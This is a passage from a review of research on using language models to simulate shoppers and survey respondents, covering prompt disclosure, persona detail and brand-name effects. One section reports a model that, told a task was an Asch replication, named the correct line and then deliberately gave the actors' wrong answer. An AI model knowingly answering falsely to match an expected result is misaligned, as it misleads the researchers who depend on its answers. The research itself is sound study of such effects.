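Extra detail can make a prompt more ambiguous. Gui and Toubia give the example of a customer who has recently read an article about sugar and health and now sees regular Coke, with 39 grams of sugar per can, at $4.99 plus a soda tax. The text does not show whether the experimenter varied the price, the article or the sugar label. Their preferred remedy is to disclose the experimental design to the model. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (Kong, Jin and Zhang, 2026) reports that specifying the design was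 enough to align four models, including GPT-5, with people on this grocery task.

### Diapers with a competitor at 30 cents

Other researchers have chosen to state the competitor's price despite the risk. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, first released in December 2025, Sun and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4o choose between Pampers diapers, Huggies diapers and neither. Huggies always cost 30 cents per diaper, while Pampers ranged from 25 to 40 cents in one-cent steps. They ran each of the 16 prompts 1,000 times at a temperature of 1. They cite Gui and Toubia's warning about blinded prompts as their reason for including the competitor's price and detailed context.

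As context, Sun and Zhang briefly described Pampers as soft, with a wetness indicator, and Huggies as fitting snugly and helping to prevent leaks. They added these descriptions because without them the model tended simply to compare the two prices, as they confirmed in a side test. Much the same happened with Coca-Cola, in a larger model and a different product category.

With the descriptions, the demand curve was more plausible, though its shape still changed at the competitor's price of 30 cents. Below that price, the model almost always chose Pampers. Above it, the share of Pampers declined gradually to about half at 34 cents, with small upticks at 35 and 40 cents that may be related to round numbers. The fitted logit model has a price coefficient of −0.463 for each cent and a baseline appeal that is 2.57 higher for Pampers than for Huggies, so the simulated customer would pay about 5.6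 cents more per diaper for Pampers (2.57 / 0.463). A competitor's price in the prompt therefore need not produce a step function if the prompt also gives another reason to choose.

It is uncertain how much of the difference from the Coca-Cola result is due to the descriptions, because Sun and Zhang also used a different model, a higher temperature, a narrower range of prices and named brands, whereas Gui and Toubia's competitor was anonymous. Sun and Zhang's side test comes closest to isolating the descriptions, but they report only the direction of the result. Their curve is plausible but not necessarily accurate. They did not survey any people about diapers, because they were studying how to measure a model's choices with fewer runs.

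Sun and Zhang's method records the model's probabilities for the brands at the point in the answer where it names one, instead of only the brand it names. Suppose a price cut raises the probability of Pampers from 0.01 to 0.49. If the researcher always takes the likeliest brand, the choice is Huggies both times, which hides the effect of the price cut. Averaged over many runs, probabilities and choices lead to the same market shares, but using probabilities takes fewer runs. Sun and Zhang needed 5 runs per price with probabilities and 93 with choices to have a 95% chance of estimating the price coefficient to within 10% of its value in the full data.

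Asking the model to state its choice probabilities was not a workable substitute for observing its actual choices, because the two methods produced markedly different demand curves.

The reduction in runs is useful to anyone comparing prompts, since 93 runs could cover 18 wordings five times each instead of a single wording. Sun and Zhang held their wording fixed and left prompt optimisation to future research. They repeated the study with GPT-5.2 after "minor prompt adjustments" and found that probabilities still needed fewer runs, though the reduction was smaller, at about sixfold. Since the model and the prompt changed together, the repeat does not isolate the effect of wording.

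### From 14 to 30 personal variables

If one stated price can dominate a decision, a long list of personal details might do so too, or the details might balance one another. Gui and Toubia tested this using real people's characteristics from *Twin-2K-500* (2025). They and four colleagues had built this dataset from over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions. These people had also answered the pricing survey, with the same 40 products and 11 price levels, so the researchers could compare simulated and human purchases directly.

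They began with 14 demographic variables and added others in 11 steps. The table shows the mean absolute error of the simulated purchase probabilities across the combinations of product and price.

| Variables in the persona | Added at this step | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Demographics only | 0.225 |
| 15 | Difficulty spending or limiting spending | 0.097 |
| 17 | Impatience (two measures) | 0.099 |
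| 18 | Risk aversion | 0.141 |
| 19 | Loss aversion | 0.148 |
| 20 | Financial literacy | 0.152 |
| 21 | Numeracy | 0.171 |
| 22 | Mental accounting | 0.165 |
| 23 | Tendency to seek the best option | 0.170 |
| 24 | Minimalism | 0.184 |
| 25 | Environmental attitudes | 0.203 |
| 30 | Five personality traits | 0.193 |

One variable, the "tightwad-spendthrift" score, cut the error by more than half. The prompt gave the person's score and percentile and explained that low scores mean difficulty spending money and high scores mean difficulty controlling it. Most additions after that made the predictions worse. The full persona lost about three quarters of the improvement but still did better than demographics alone.

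In an ordinary regression with enough data, irrelevant controls do little harm. Gui and Toubia suggest that simulations differ because of focalism. Few shoppers think about their attitude to lotteries when they buy paper towels, but a model may use a risk-aversion score if the prompt reports one. Gui and Toubia offer this as a possible explanation and do not test it.

Focalism would mean that the model gives the new variables too much weight, but the same numbers also fit dilution, in which it gives the spending score too little. The spending score might be the only really useful line in the persona, and each added line might dilute its influence. The error would then drift back towards its starting point, which is roughly what it did.

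The dataset is sufficient to distinguish focalism from dilution. One could regress the human and the simulated purchases on the personal variables at each step. If focalism is the cause, risk aversion should predict the simulated purchases more strongly than the human ones as soon as the prompt mentions it. If dilution is the cause, the link between the spending score and the simulated purchases should weaken as the persona gets longer. It would also help to run a placebo test that gives each persona another person's risk-aversion score, or an equally long irrelevant line, and checks whether the error rises as much.

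Another limitation is that Gui and Toubia added the variables in one fixed order, so the jump when they added risk aversion could be due to risk aversion or to the number of variables already included. Shuffling the order would separate the two explanations. The test shows that a longer persona can be worse than a shorter one, but it does not establish that 15 is the right number of variables.

### Detailed personas in surveys

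The weights a model gives to a persona's characteristics have been easier to study in opinion surveys, where thousands of people have reported both their characteristics and their views. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) came close to running the regression that would test for focalism. Suchecki and Florès gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini descriptions of 14,000 real respondents to the European Social Survey, from 28 countries. Each persona had 31 attributes: the country, nine facts about the person's circumstances and 21 personal values, such as the importance of following rules or caring for nature. The models then answered 15 questions about trust, politics, immigration and other topics on which the respondents had also given their views.

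The 31 attributes predicted 19% of the variation in people's answers. The persona predicted 2.4 times as much variation in GPT-5-mini's answers and 3.2 times as much in Gemini's. The models' answers depended especially on attributes close in meaning to the question. On whether the government should reduce income differences, the value placed on equal treatment accounted for 67% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers and 14% in people's. The country people lived in predicted their answers better than that value did.

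Focalism would produce this pattern, but the models' answers depended on about as wide a range of attributes as people's did. On average, the three strongest attributes accounted for 58% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers, 54% in Gemini's and 60% in people's. The models' answers depended on different attributes, however, and the persona as a whole affected them much more than it affected people's.

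Suchecki and Florès then removed the three strongest attributes for each question from 1,000 of the personas and had GPT-5-mini answer again. About half of the persona-related variation disappeared, whether they deleted the attributes or replaced their values with "not recorded", so the model had been using them. The 28 remaining attributes also explained about 25% more variation in absolute terms than they had when the persona was complete. Deleting an overused attribute therefore shifts some of its influence to the attributes that remain.

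The personal values always came last in the persona, right before the question, which may have added to their influence. But their position can't explain why caring for nature dominated the climate questions and following rules dominated the question about obedience, since the order was the same for every question. All of this evidence concerns attitudes, and a shopping decision may have no personal value as closely related in meaning as these were to their questions.

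Relying more on the persona did not make the models good at predicting individuals. Gemini's answers correlated at 0.28 with those of the people the personas described, and GPT-5-mini's at 0.26. A simple regression on the same attributes reached 0.44, though it had the advantage of being trained on human answers.

In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) tested whether a persona is better than none. They gave two small open models 31 questions from the World Values Survey, with and without eight demographic facts about a real American respondent. Adding the persona barely changed the share of correct answers, which went from 37.0% to 36.6% for Llama-2-13B and from 39.1% to 39.8% for Qwen3-4B. Random guessing would have scored 27.3%.

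The average change was small, but the changes were larger on a few questions and in small groups. Among respondents who had never had a job, Llama's accuracy fell from 39.2% to 30.6% when it received the persona. Estimates for such small groups are noisy, but these are also the groups for which researchers have the fewest human answers to check the model against.

Both models are far weaker than those Suchecki and Florès used, so a stronger model might make better use of the same eight facts. The type of detail probably matters too, because demographics are weak predictors of most opinions, while a stated value can nearly reveal the answer. Similarly, Gui and Toubia found a large error with 14 demographic variables and a much smaller one after adding a single score for spending habits.

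*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) notes that earlier work had shown richer personal histories can help but had left open which kinds do. To find out, Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, used GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, to predict individual purchases of the 40 grocery products in the *Twin-2K-500* data. When the model was given a person's full survey transcript, it predicted 57% of purchase decisions correctly in one wave of the survey and 56% in a repeat of the same questions. The researchers then replaced the transcript with the person's answers to seven questions, four about restraint in spending and three about a taste for distinctive brands, along with a written rule for when each should matter. Accuracy rose to 62% and 63%. The survey respondents gave the same answer in both waves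 85% of the time.

An automated procedure picked the seven questions and the rule using 20 people and 20 products. The researchers then tested them on 30 other people and 20 other products. Three other models, including the full-size GPT-5.4, also read the whole transcript, and none did detectably better than the small model given the seven answers.

Spending restraint was useful in both studies of the grocery products, but the studies share a dataset and so do not confirm each other independently. Deng and colleagues shortened the persona to seven answers and added a rule learned from human purchases at the same time, so either or both changes could have produced the gain. Giving the model the seven answers without the rule would show how much of the gain came from leaving out the other answers.

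## The same grocery study with the experimental design disclosed to the model

Adding facts to the prompt had mixed results, so Gui and Toubia prefer to tell the model about the experiment itself. They base this on a proof that no model can correctly answer two questions that have identical wording but different answers.

### One prompt for two questions

Gui and Toubia define a prompting strategy as a function *s* that assigns a prompt to every question a researcher might ask. A strategy is ambiguous if two questions with different correct answers get the same prompt. Call the questions q₁ and q₂, their correct answers a₁ and a₂, and the shared prompt p. Then

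s(q₁) = s(q₂) = p, although a₁ ≠ a₂

The model *f* receives only the prompt, so it gives the answer f(p) to both questions. If f(p) equals a₁, it is wrong for q₂, and if it equals a₂, it is wrong for q₁. A better model can't fix this, because the prompt doesn't contain the information that distinguishes the two questions.

The blinded prompt in the grocery study can be read as a question about a $5 price that a researcher sets (q₁) or one that customers happen to encounter (q₂). If D is the price and Y is a purchase, the answer to q₁ is P(Y|do(D)) and the answer to q₂ is P(Y|D), where "do" means that someone set the price regardless of the circumstances.

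The two answers can even be opposite in direction. Suppose a supermarket and a station kiosk sell the same drink to equal numbers of customers. The supermarket charges $4 on nine days out of ten and $5 on the tenth, and the kiosk does the reverse.

| Shop | Customers who buy at $4 | Customers who buy at $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supermarket | 50% | 30% |
| Kiosk | 80% | 60% |

In each shop, raising the price from $4 to $5 lowers the purchase rate by 20 percentage points. If a researcher sets the price in both shops, the overall purchase rate falls from 65% at $4 to 45% at $5. But on ordinary days, an observer sees it rise from 53% to 57%, because 90% of the people who see the $5 price are thirsty travellers at the kiosk.

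Gui and Toubia write this as Y = βD + U, where β is the effect of the price and U is everything else that affects purchases. A regression on observed data estimates β + Cov(U, D)/Var(D). In the example, that is −0.20 + 0.24 = 0.04, the four-point rise the observer sees.

The proof holds for every model, but it does not show which of the two questions a model will answer. A researcher who only wants to know the effect of setting a price could use a model that always answers that question, even if its answers to the other question are wrong. Gui and Toubia expect models to tend to answer the observational question, in which the price was observed rather than set, but only an experiment can show whether they do.

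### What the unblinded prompt adds

Gui and Toubia recommend stating both which treatment is random and what distribution it comes from. They put this information in the system prompt.

| Element | Blinded system prompt | Unblinded system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the model | A customer | An expert in predicting customer behaviour |
| Occasion | Not stated | A customer is answering a survey about buying this product |
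| Origin of the price | Not stated | Drawn at random, with equal chances, between a stated minimum and maximum |
| What the customer knows | Not stated | Sees one price and does not know that it is random |
| Task | Fill in the blank without extra text | The same |

They compared the two prompts on OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, including reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The unblinded prompt lowered the mean absolute error for every model, by as little as 1% and as much as more than 60%.

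For GPT-4o-mini, disclosure reduced the error by a quarter, from 0.532 to 0.397. Predicting a 50% purchase rate for every product at every price would give an error of at most 0.5, so the blinded simulation did worse than that constant forecast. Even an error of 0.397 would beat it only if most human purchase rates were above 90% or below 10%. In Gui and Toubia's persona test, a blinded prompt with demographics and a score for spending habits had an error of 0.097, although they measured it against a different group of people. Adding disclosure to that persona would be an obvious next step.

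Mean absolute error also measures only indirectly the response to price, which disclosure should correct. Suppose 50% of people buy at $4 and 30% at $5. A simulation that gives 90% and 70% has an error of 0.40 but gets the effect of price right. One that gives 40% at both prices has an error of 0.10 but misses the effect. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) reports that, across several models and datasets, making simulated answers statistically more like human ones did not make the treatment effects more accurate.

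Disclosure also seems to have improved the shape of the demand curve. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of language-model research in psychology, describes the 2023 version of Gui and Toubia's paper as restoring plausible demand curves through disclosure. The review warns that describing the experiment to the model may also change the psychological process the researcher wants to simulate.

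### Training with and without disclosure

Gui and Toubia then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on their human survey answers. They sorted the 40 products into four groups: drinks, refrigerated and frozen food, snacks and bakery goods, and household and pet supplies. They trained a model on three groups, tested it on the fourth, and repeated this until each group had been tested. The model tested on drinks, for example, had not been trained on people's responses to drink prices. The people, wording and relative price levels were the same in training and testing, so the test measures only transfer to new products.

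They tried all four combinations of the two system prompts in training and testing. In a second round, they added 10,000 records of Amazon purchases to the training data. These records are a poor guide to price effects because they don't include cases where a customer saw a product and decided against it.

| Training data | System prompt for the survey answers in training | Error, blinded test | Error, unblinded test |
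|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Survey | Blinded | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Survey | Unblinded | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Survey and Amazon | Blinded | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Survey and Amazon | Unblinded | 0.145 | 0.120 |

The columns differ only in the test prompt, and rows with the same training data differ only in the training prompt. With the survey data alone, changing the test prompt lowered the error from 0.134 to 0.128, and changing the training prompt lowered it to 0.130. Changing both lowered it to 0.113, a larger drop than the two separate drops combined. Gui and Toubia give no margins of error with these figures, so the smallest differences may be noise.

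Most of the improvement came from the human data. Training reduced the error from 0.532 to 0.134 without disclosure, using the same ambiguous prompt in training and testing. This is consistent with the proof, since the trained model may now answer the observational question badly. But it shows that a blinded prompt can work fairly well once a model has been trained to answer the question the researcher means.

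An error of 0.113 may also be closer to the best possible score than it looks. For each combination of product and price, about 90 people answered and the researchers drew 50 simulated answers. If the true purchase probability were 0.5 for both the people and the model, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.07.

Disclosure mattered more once the Amazon records were in the training data. Adding them raised the error from 0.134 to 0.233 when all prompts were blinded, but only from 0.113 to 0.120 when all prompts were unblinded. Gui and Toubia conclude that telling the model where the data came from lets it weight the experimental answers correctly.

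Another explanation is that the unblinded prompt acted as a label for the survey answers. The Amazon examples always had the "customer" system prompt. In blinded training the survey answers had it too, but in unblinded training they had their own. Any distinctive tag might have let the model separate the two sources, even one unrelated to randomisation.

Two other results in the table suggest that labelling is only part of the explanation. The error of the model trained only on blinded prompts still fell from 0.233 to 0.126 when the researchers tested it with the unblinded one. The model with separate system prompts was trained on the "customer" prompt only with completed Amazon purchases. If it had relied on that prompt as a label, it should have answered "purchase" almost every time in the blinded test, but its error there was only 0.145. It may have used the wording of the question instead,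 since the Amazon version mentions shopping online. Training with an arbitrary tag such as "source A" on the survey answers would show how much protection a label gives by itself.

### Separating disclosure from the other changes

Even without fine-tuning, the effect of disclosure cannot be separated from the effects of other changes to the system prompt. The unblinded version has the model predict customers' choices instead of acting as a customer, which may change its answers whether or not the price is random. It also mentions a survey, and people may say in surveys that they would buy things they would not buy in a shop.

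The tested prices ran from zero to twice the regular price. If the prompt gave these limits, the range for the 12-pack of Coca-Cola was zero to $16.52, with the regular price of $8.26 at the midpoint. A model can use that range to judge whether $5 is cheap for this product, even if it understands nothing about random assignment.

To separate the effects of these changes, a researcher could mention the survey in every prompt and independently vary whether the model answers as a customer or as a predictor, whether the prompt gives the price range, and whether it describes the price as random. With the original 440 combinations of product and price and 50 draws each, the resulting eight prompts would require 176,000 answers per model. A ninth prompt could give the same range but describe the price as the one the shop normally charges. If the model distinguishes the two questions, this prompt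 should move its answers back towards the observational pattern.

Repeating Gui and Toubia's fill-in-the-blank test with the unblinded prompt would also help, because it would directly test whether disclosure holds the unstated facts constant. The test would show whether the model still fills in a higher price for a competing product when the price of the product being studied is higher.

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, offer a more general version of this test. They ask the simulated person about things that the treatment could not have changed, such as race or citizenship, and compare the answers under the two treatments. They measure the shift as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of answer shares. If 50% of the simulated people are citizens under one treatment and 60% under the other, the shift is 0.10. They found such shifts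 in models from several companies, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash, so the problem is not confined to GPT-4o-mini.

They propose specifying more of the persona. In a survey experiment, adding general demographics at first increased the shifts for several models, while adding answers to questions closely related to the treatment and the outcome reduced them. They did not test disclosure, but their measure would work just as well for comparing blinded and unblinded prompts.

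Kong and colleagues found disclosure sufficient for the grocery task and also tried it in a game where the model remained a participant. Four players decide in turn whether to buy a product that is worth either $3.50 or nothing, with equal probability. Each starts with $4 and pays $1 for every period of waiting, and each earlier purchase makes the wait longer. In one condition nobody knows the product's value, and in the other about half the players do. An empty queue in the second condition suggests that the product is worth nothing, and uninformed players in the human study bought less often when they saw one.

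With the original instructions, GPT-4o tended in the opposite direction from people. When Kong and colleagues described both conditions and told the model which one it was in, the effect went in the same direction as in people. The role had not changed, so the improvement here came from the added description. But GPT-4o now never bought when the wait was longer than one period, whereas people sometimes did. In its written reasoning, it compared $4 with an expected payoff of $4 minus the waiting cost plus $1.75, and ignored what the queue might indicate about quality.

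The simulation reproduced both human patterns only after the researchers added an instruction to consider "what the observable cue suggests" and update beliefs accordingly. Because the study tested whether people read a queue as a sign of quality, that instruction nearly gave the model the answer.

### Predicting an outcome and taking part

Chen, Hu and Lu (2024), in *Simulating Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 Turbo as both predictor and participant on 15 published field experiments from marketing and information systems. In "observer mode", the model received a summary of the experiment and chose among the real conclusion, its reverse and a statement of no relationship. In "participant mode", it received a second-person account of one condition that did not mention an experiment, and answered as someone in that situation. The model was right in 66% of cases as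 an observer and 47.9% as a participant.

The two modes differed in what the model knew and how the researchers scored it, as well as in its role, so this result is weaker support for Gui and Toubia's change of role than it looks. As an observer, the model saw the whole design and could score a third by guessing. As a participant, it gave five answers per condition, and the researchers checked only whether the average difference was in the right direction, leaving out conclusions that the answers could not settle. They attribute much of the participant's poor score to details lost when they rewrote each study in the second person.

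On five newer papers that the model is unlikely to have seen in training, the ranking reversed, with 60.2% for the observer and 66.7% for the participant. The participant's figure is based on only 14 conclusions, so it does not establish that the participant role works better, but the reversal makes the observer's earlier lead a weak basis for choosing a role.

More recent simulations of participants have produced better results. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the personas of real respondents and had it take part in three foreign-policy experiments. When the simulated participants decided alone, their results matched the human results in all three experiments on whether the treatment had a detectable effect and in which direction. When they deliberated in groups, the direction matched in five of six comparisons. Zhu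 and colleagues conclude that such simulations can help researchers choose which treatments to test on people. However, the human experiments were published in 2022, so GPT-4o's training data may have included accounts of them.

### Guessing the hypothesis

Disclosing the design would be a bad idea if participants used it to give the researcher the expected result. People seem less likely to do this than the tradition of blinding suggests. In studies with more than 12,000 people, Mummolo and Peterson (*Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*) told randomly chosen participants what the experimenter hoped to find, and this did not alter the treatment effects. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* likewise found that people who learned the hypothesis believed it was the purpose of the study but did not behave differently. In their 2026 review, *How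 Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude that the potential impact of these effects is limited.

Language models have usually read about many famous experiments and can often guess a study's aim. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, revised September 2026) reports a test of whether models could infer the aim from the instructions used in published simulations of social behaviour. Six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, inferred it correctly in 65.2% of cases overall and in about 84% of cases involving strategic games. Older models did so in 50.8% of cases in a smaller pilot. The paper recommends that simulated participants not know the design or the hypothesis, which is the opposite of Gui and Toubia's recommendation.

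A model that can name an experiment's aim when asked may not act on it. Bose (2026) tested whether models do in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* by running the same tasks with and without the name of the experiment. One was Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several actors give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the real participant answers. When Bose called it a group task, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never followed the actors. When he called it a replication of the Asch experiment, the model followed them in 83.3% of trials, compared with about 37% for people. It stated the correct line and then deliberately chose the actors' answer.

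Naming the experiment also created a framing effect. In Bose's tests, the model chose a safe option more often when the text described outcomes as gains rather than losses, by 0.02 without the name and 0.62 with it. The name had little or no effect on two other biases, anchoring and sunk cost, and it left conformity near zero in two Llama models. Most of the results come from a single model. Bose did not try a wrong name, which would show whether the model recognises the experiment or just follows the label.

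Gui and Toubia's unblinded prompt doesn't mention a bias or a hypothesis, but a random price in a purchase survey makes the expected result easy to guess. Because people do buy less when prices rise, a model's answers would move closer to the human data whether it had correctly understood the experiment or merely repeated the textbook result. Asking the model to predict what customers would do, instead of answering as a customer, removes any reason to please the experimenter, but the model could still rely on the textbook result.

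A researcher could distinguish the two explanations using a study where the obvious hypothesis is wrong. In Brand and colleagues' laptop study, richer people were hardly more likely to buy than poorer ones, but the simulated income groups differed enormously. If telling the model that the study compares income groups widened the simulated gap, disclosure would be pushing the model towards the expected result and away from what people do.

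## Skincare and soft drinks: showing, hiding and inventing brand names

Besides choosing how much of the experimental design to disclose, researchers must decide whether to show brand names. A name such as CeraVe adds information that is not elsewhere in the prompt, because the model was trained on reviews, advertisements and advice that mention it. Researchers can mask the name to measure how much an answer depends on it. However, most controlled tests of masking ask the model to recommend a product, which is a different task from answering as a customer.

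### One real brand among nine invented ones

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, gave models lists of ten skincare products that all had the same ingredients, the same price, a 4.5-star rating and 5,000 reviews. One product had a real brand, such as CeraVe for moisturiser or EltaMD for sunscreen. The other nine had invented names, such as PureGlow Essence and HydraSync Therapy, which the researchers had screened to make sure the models did not recognise them. The user in the prompt was a 25-year-old programmer with oily skin who asked which one product the model would pick for him. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash answered in English and Chinese.

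Chu and Hou's "incumbent advantage index" divides the real brand's recommendation rate by the 10% expected by chance, so a value of 1 means no preference. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials, which gives the maximum index of 10.

The researchers chose brands that the models already ranked highly. In English, each real brand appeared in every top-five list the models gave for its category. In Chinese, EltaMD appeared in at most 20% of such lists but still won every trial, so a brand evidently doesn't have to be in a model's usual top five to beat nine names the model has never seen.

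### The smallest advantage that changed the choice

Chu and Hou then paired the real brand with an invented one and made the invented product better in one respect at a time. The table shows how often the three models chose the invented brand, on average.

| Advantage of the invented brand | Higher rating | Lower price | More reviews | Better ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
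| Smallest tested | 64.3% | 66.8% | 79.7% | 77.3% |
| Second smallest | 76.7% | 79.0% | 87.4% | 86.3% |
| Largest | 75.1% | 81.5% | 89.0% | 76.6% |

They interpolate between the first two rows to estimate that the invented brand would win half the trials with an extra 0.075 stars, a 7.3% discount or 1.6 times as many reviews. But the reported figures imply that the smallest advantages tested were 0.1 stars and a 10% discount, so the 50% point could be anywhere between zero and those values.

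The models also differed widely. With the smallest rating advantage, GPT-4o-mini chose the invented brand in 92% of trials, Gemini in 83% and Claude in 22%. Claude's rate levelled off at 42.5% as the rating advantage grew, so the break-even point of 0.075 stars does not apply to it.

These results fit poorly with the usual logit model in conjoint analysis, which gives a brand a fixed value. The first 10% discount raised the invented brand's log-odds of winning by 4.0, and the next 10% raised them by only 0.6. A logit model fitted only to the 10% and 20% discounts and extended back to equal prices would predict that the invented brand wins 52% of trials there, but it won 3.6%. Pooling three language models with different thresholds may explain some of the drop from 4.0 to 0.6. Still, an estimate from products with clearly different prices can miss most of the brand's influence on products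 that cost the same.

The paired trials don't fit the lists of ten either. In a simple logit model, a brand that wins 94% to 96% of pairs should win only about 64% to 75% of choices against nine such rivals, but the real brand won all of them. The wording may be one reason. The template Chu and Hou print for paired choices in a later experiment tells the model to choose "Based on description, price, rating, and review count", whereas the list prompt asks only which product it would pick. If the graded test used the same template, its instructions directed the model to the product data and away from the brand. Testing lists and pairs with the same wording would show whether the wording explains the difference.

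### How a brand can decide every tie and explain little variance

Chu and Hou also ran an experiment with 14,395 trials in which the models ranked ten products. They varied the product data (ratings, prices and reviews), the position in the list and the brand. Product data explained 82.4% of the variance in rank, position 6.5% and brand 1.2%. Position also affects choices in simulated web shops.

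The last figure is so low because the brand made a large difference only when the product data was middling. In that case, real brands had an average rank of 1.50 and invented ones 5.62. With the best data, both ranked first, and with the worst, real brands averaged 9.61 and invented ones 9.98.

Suppose a model chooses between a known brand and an unknown one in 100 trials. Each brand has the better product in 45 trials, and the other 10 are ties. If the model always chooses the better product and breaks every tie in favor of the known brand, the known brand wins 55 trials, compared with an expected 50 if the name had no effect. The product data decide 90% of these trials. If all 100 were ties, the same preference would give the known brand 100 wins.

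The 1.2% therefore depends on the products in the experiment as well as on the models. If Chu and Hou had included only middling products, the product data would not have varied, so it could not have explained anything. Among very similar moisturisers, the brand could matter far more than its share of the variance suggests.

### Clinical claims and changes of tone

Marketing copy could also decide the choice when Chu and Hou kept the product data equal. They added claims to the invented brand's description that dermatologists had helped develop the product and that a peer-reviewed trial with 120 participants had shown it to work. The brand's win rate rose from about 4% to 73.3%, an increase they calculate is worth as much as 0.17 extra stars or a 15.3% discount. With copy about limited stock, the win rate was only 11.6%.

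A stronger version of the claim named a Stanford laboratory, a journal and an award. It raised the win rate with GPT-4o-mini from 68.8% to 92.5% but lowered it with Claude from 55.0% to 8.8%. The conversion into stars doesn't work for Claude, because the milder claim won more trials than the rating advantages did.

The trial was fictitious, but a customer who believed in it would have a good reason to switch. Because the copy added a factual claim, its effect can't be attributed to wording alone. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, tested wording more strictly. They rewrote real product pages in three ways, including a more authoritative style, and kept only rewrites that neither added nor removed facts. On average, a rewrite moved a page up by 0.02 positions in a ranking of five, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

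The clinical claim also lost most of its effect when every competitor made it. When one of nine invented brands used it, the real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 19.8%. When all nine used it, the real brand's share was 93.8%.

### A preference for known names or a penalty on unknown ones

The models might favour familiar brands or avoid unfamiliar names. Chu and Hou argue against a general penalty on unknown names, based on a smaller test with USB cables and batteries. Invented brands needed only about 0.09 extra stars to win half the trials, and they would expect real distrust to require more. At the smallest rating advantage, invented brands beat Duracell more often (67.3%) than they beat Anker (43.4%), which a uniform penalty would not explain.

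This argument rules out a large penalty but not a smaller one. When a model chooses between a real brand and an invented one, a bonus for the first and an equal penalty for the second lead to the same choices. A model could also penalise all unknown names and give Anker a larger bonus than Duracell. To separate the two effects, an experiment needs real brands that differ in how well known they are.

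Monaco and colleagues ran such an experiment with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. For each of 24 shopping questions from the Italian market, the models ranked five full product pages. The researchers changed only the names on one page. That page had an average rank of 3.21 with its true brand and product names and 3.65 with invented ones. When the product name was always invented, a less popular real brand ranked 0.19 positions above an invented brand. A more popular and a less popular real brand differed by only 0.05 positions, which was not statistically significant.

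Recognition seems to have mattered more than popularity, which fits a penalty on unknown names better than a bonus for famous ones. EltaMD's perfect record in Chinese also fits this explanation. The five pages described different products, so the experiment also shows that a name can matter when products are not identical. But Monaco and colleagues deliberately chose pages that ranked near the middle, where Chu and Hou found the largest brand effect.

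To mask a page, Monaco and colleagues replaced the brand name, product names, technology names, codes and web addresses. When they asked the models to guess the original brand, 38% of the guesses were still right. The models may not make such guesses when they are only ranking pages, so 38% is an upper limit on how often the mask failed.

Generic labels have their own associations. Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim (2024), in *Global is Good, Local is Bad?*, found that four models tended to link global brands with positive words and local brands with negative ones. The link was often stronger when the prompt said "global brand" or "local brand" instead of naming one. In a separate task, the user stated their country and asked which of two equally expensive brands to buy. Three of the four models usually chose the local one.

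A choice experiment that replaces one of two real brand names with an invented one compares a known brand with an unknown one. That suits a company about to launch a new brand. A researcher who wants to reduce the influence of brands on the other estimates would do better to give every product an invented name and rotate the names among the products.

### Neutrogena, Neutrovia and named sources

Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, come closer to simulating buyers. Their simulator gives artificial shoppers a persona, a memory of past purchases and ratings, and a daily routine, and lets them browse recommended products. The shoppers run on Qwen3-8B, a small open model that the researchers trained further on explanations of real users' actions. In one test, they changed the brand name "Neutrogena" to "Neutrovia" without changing the other content or the chance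 of being recommended. After ten rounds of interaction, the original had 468 likes and the renamed version had 332, which is 29% fewer.

This result shows that a brand name can affect simulated shoppers as well as recommendations. It does not show a bias, because real shoppers may also prefer Neutrogena to a name they have never heard of, and the researchers did not test the same substitution with people. They also report the effect for only one brand, without a margin of error.

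The invented name, Neutrovia, looks so much like Neutrogena that the model might have given it some of Neutrogena's reputation or treated it as a counterfeit. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found that models tend to treat different versions of a source's name alike when they look similar. If the model treated Neutrovia like Neutrogena, 29% understates the effect of the brand. Repeating the test with several unrelated names would help check this.

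Khan and colleagues attached the names of different news outlets, journals and online shops to equivalent content and had 12 models choose between them. The effect of a name depended on the subject. Models chose products labelled as from Best Buy in 97% of electronics comparisons but 51% of grocery comparisons. A single brand coefficient estimated across several product categories would hide this difference.

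In a test with real news stories, telling the models to disregard the source had little effect and sometimes strengthened their existing preference, whereas removing the source names changed their selections substantially. For a researcher who wants choices that don't depend on brands, removing the names looks more promising than asking the model to ignore them.

### What people choose when they can't see the label

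People's choices depend on brands too, so a simulation in which names had no effect would be unrealistic. Bronnenberg, Dubé and Sanders (2020), in *Consumer Misinformation and the Brand Premium*, ran blind taste tests in five stores of Mariano's, an American supermarket chain. Each shopper compared a leading brand (Oreo cookies, Chobani yogurt or Breyers ice cream) with the chain's own version.

Before tasting, 81% of the shoppers agreed that the chain's own food products were as good as the national brands, but only 44% expected to prefer the own-brand sample. When they tasted the samples without labels, 72% preferred the own-brand one. After learning which sample they had chosen, 84% said they would buy the own-brand product next time.

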